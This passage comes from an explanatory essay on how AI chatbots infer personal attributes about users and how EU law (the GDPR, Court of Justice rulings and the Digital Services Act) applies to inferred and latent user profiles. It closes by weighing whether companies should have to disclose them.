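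Agarwalla and Sayer tested only the combinations of forum and attribute that had looked promising in earlier runs, so the averages don't represent Reddit as a whole. Some comments also stated the attribute outright, with phrases such as "I'm a single male". A forum's subject was a poor guide to what its members revealed. For example, comments about basic income revealed more about their writers than comments in a forum devoted to one personality type.

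Rewording a request can remove some of these clues. Dash and colleagues trained models to turn requests such as "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the rewritten requests no longer attributed the sensitive information to the user. A chatbot could still infer that the user probably smokes cannabis.

### Access and correction under EU law

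The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data in Article 4(1) as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This covers false information and information the person didn't supply. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the EU Court of Justice held that the definition includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on an exam script. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. If a travel site labels a customer's account "low income", the label is her personal data even if it is wrong.

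By this standard, nearly all the memories that Dash and colleagues studied are personal data, because they belong to a user's account. The researchers reported 28% because they used a language model that applied the definition more narrowly. Names were the most common item it found.

Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU Court of Justice applied these restrictions to information that reveals sexual orientation only indirectly, such as the name of a person's partner. A chatbot company that stores a guess about a user's religion can't avoid Article 9 just because the user never mentioned her religion.

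Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, includes inferred data in this right and gives the results of personalisation as an example. The participants in the ChatGPT audit used Article 15 to obtain their histories. But in *YS and Others* (C-141/12, 2014), the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. A company might similarly argue that it has to hand over the label "low income" but not the reasoning behind it.

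Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, but that right is harder to apply to a guess. "70% likely to be going to a wedding" may be a correct record of the system's estimate even if the traveller is going to a funeral. In *Deldits* (C-247/23, 2025), which concerned a refugee's recorded gender, the Court judged accuracy by the purpose for which the authority had collected the data. If the travel site keeps the entry to choose suitable offers for her, the traveller has a good argument that it is inaccurate. Google lets Gemini's users edit the memory summary or file a request to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers.

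In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that companies could refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The change could make audits based on donated histories harder, depending on how regulators interpret "abuse".

### Explaining automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. For these decisions, Article 15(1)(h) entitles her, in addition to a copy of her data, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to know the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

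The Court explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome could be acceptable.

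That approach resembles faithfulness tests in which researchers change one entry and compare the results. Because the standard includes the word "actually", a plausible account of how credit scores generally work would not meet it.

The Court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. It held that national law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

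### Rules for recommender systems

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options for changing those parameters. If users can choose between several versions of a recommender, the choice must be easy to reach from the part of the interface where the recommendations appear.

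These parameters are general, so a platform could comply by saying that it recommends videos similar to those a user has watched, without telling her that it has classified her as a fan of reality television. Your Algorithm therefore shows people more about themselves than Article 27 requires.

Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines (those the Commission has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. People can use this option to avoid the user model, but it doesn't show them what the model contains. For advertising, Article 26 requires platforms to tell people the main parameters used to select them for an ad and, where applicable, how to change those parameters.

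Very large platforms also have to pay for yearly independent audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines the resulting reports. EY, which audited Meta, confirmed that the options for choosing a recommender existed and were easy to find. Its reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, and neither covered whether people understood the options or noticed any change in their recommendations, so an audit like this would not detect a control that did nothing.

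In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make a feed without profiling easier for Dutch users to reach, and to stop its apps from switching users back to the profiled feed. In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender systems, including a planned switch to a system based on the chatbot Grok. That investigation concerns how X manages the risks its recommendations create, not whether users can read their profiles.

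### What these rules don't reach

Suppose a chatbot infers from a traveller's spelling that she has little money, and suggests a shorter trip. The inference exists only in the network's activations, which the company normally discards soon after the chatbot answers. The GDPR may apply while the company processes her messages, but the right of access in Article 15 covers data that the company holds when she asks. She could get the text of the conversation, which she already has, but she has no clear right under Article 15 to make the company run a probe and produce a new description of her.

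Article 15(1)(h) would rarely help her either, because a suggested itinerary is unlikely to count as a decision with significant effects. That would change if a lender used the same inference to refuse her a loan. Article 27 of the DSA doesn't cover a private conversation with a chatbot, because it applies to platforms that spread information to the public at their users' request.

### Should companies have to disclose latent user models?

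The case for a legal duty starts from a gap in users' rights. A user has the right to access and correct a stored "low income" label, but in practice she has neither right when the same assumption exists only in a network's activations, where it can affect her just as much. Companies could gain from leaving inferences in the activations, since a readable profile brings legal obligations. Agarwalla and Sayer call for more transparency and stronger safeguards because people may not intend to disclose the attributes their writing reveals.

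Trade secrets are a weak reason to reject the duty altogether. Telling a person that a chatbot has treated her as poor reveals little about how the network works. Publishing the probes or the activations would reveal more, but that could be handled with the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which lets a regulator see the protected material and decide what to disclose.

Security is a better objection to displaying some attributes, such as a user's inferred intent. Even if the entry were read-only, a malicious user could reword a request until the display changed to "harmless". This supports withholding that entry, but displaying an estimate of someone's age seems unlikely to create the same danger.

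The most serious objection is that the readings may be wrong, as TalkTuner's and the decoder's sometimes were. A company could satisfy the law with a display that looked convincing but had little to do with the chatbot's behaviour. The duty could also harm privacy. To show a user what the network has inferred about her religion, the company would have to extract the inference as readable text, which would create a sensitive record that didn't exist before.

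A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem. Companies could be required to disclose all the personal information they add to the model's input, including memories, extracts from old chats and account details such as an email address. They would need no probe to do this, because the information is already text. OpenAI's list of sources discloses some of this information, but the company doesn't promise that the list is complete.

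When a chatbot's assumptions exist only in its activations, regulators could instead require auditors to publish how its answers vary with a user's apparent age, gender or income. Such an audit could show that the chatbot tends to plan shorter trips for people who seem poor, and the company could not dismiss the finding by disputing a probe's accuracy. The audit would not tell the traveller what the chatbot had assumed about her in a particular conversation.
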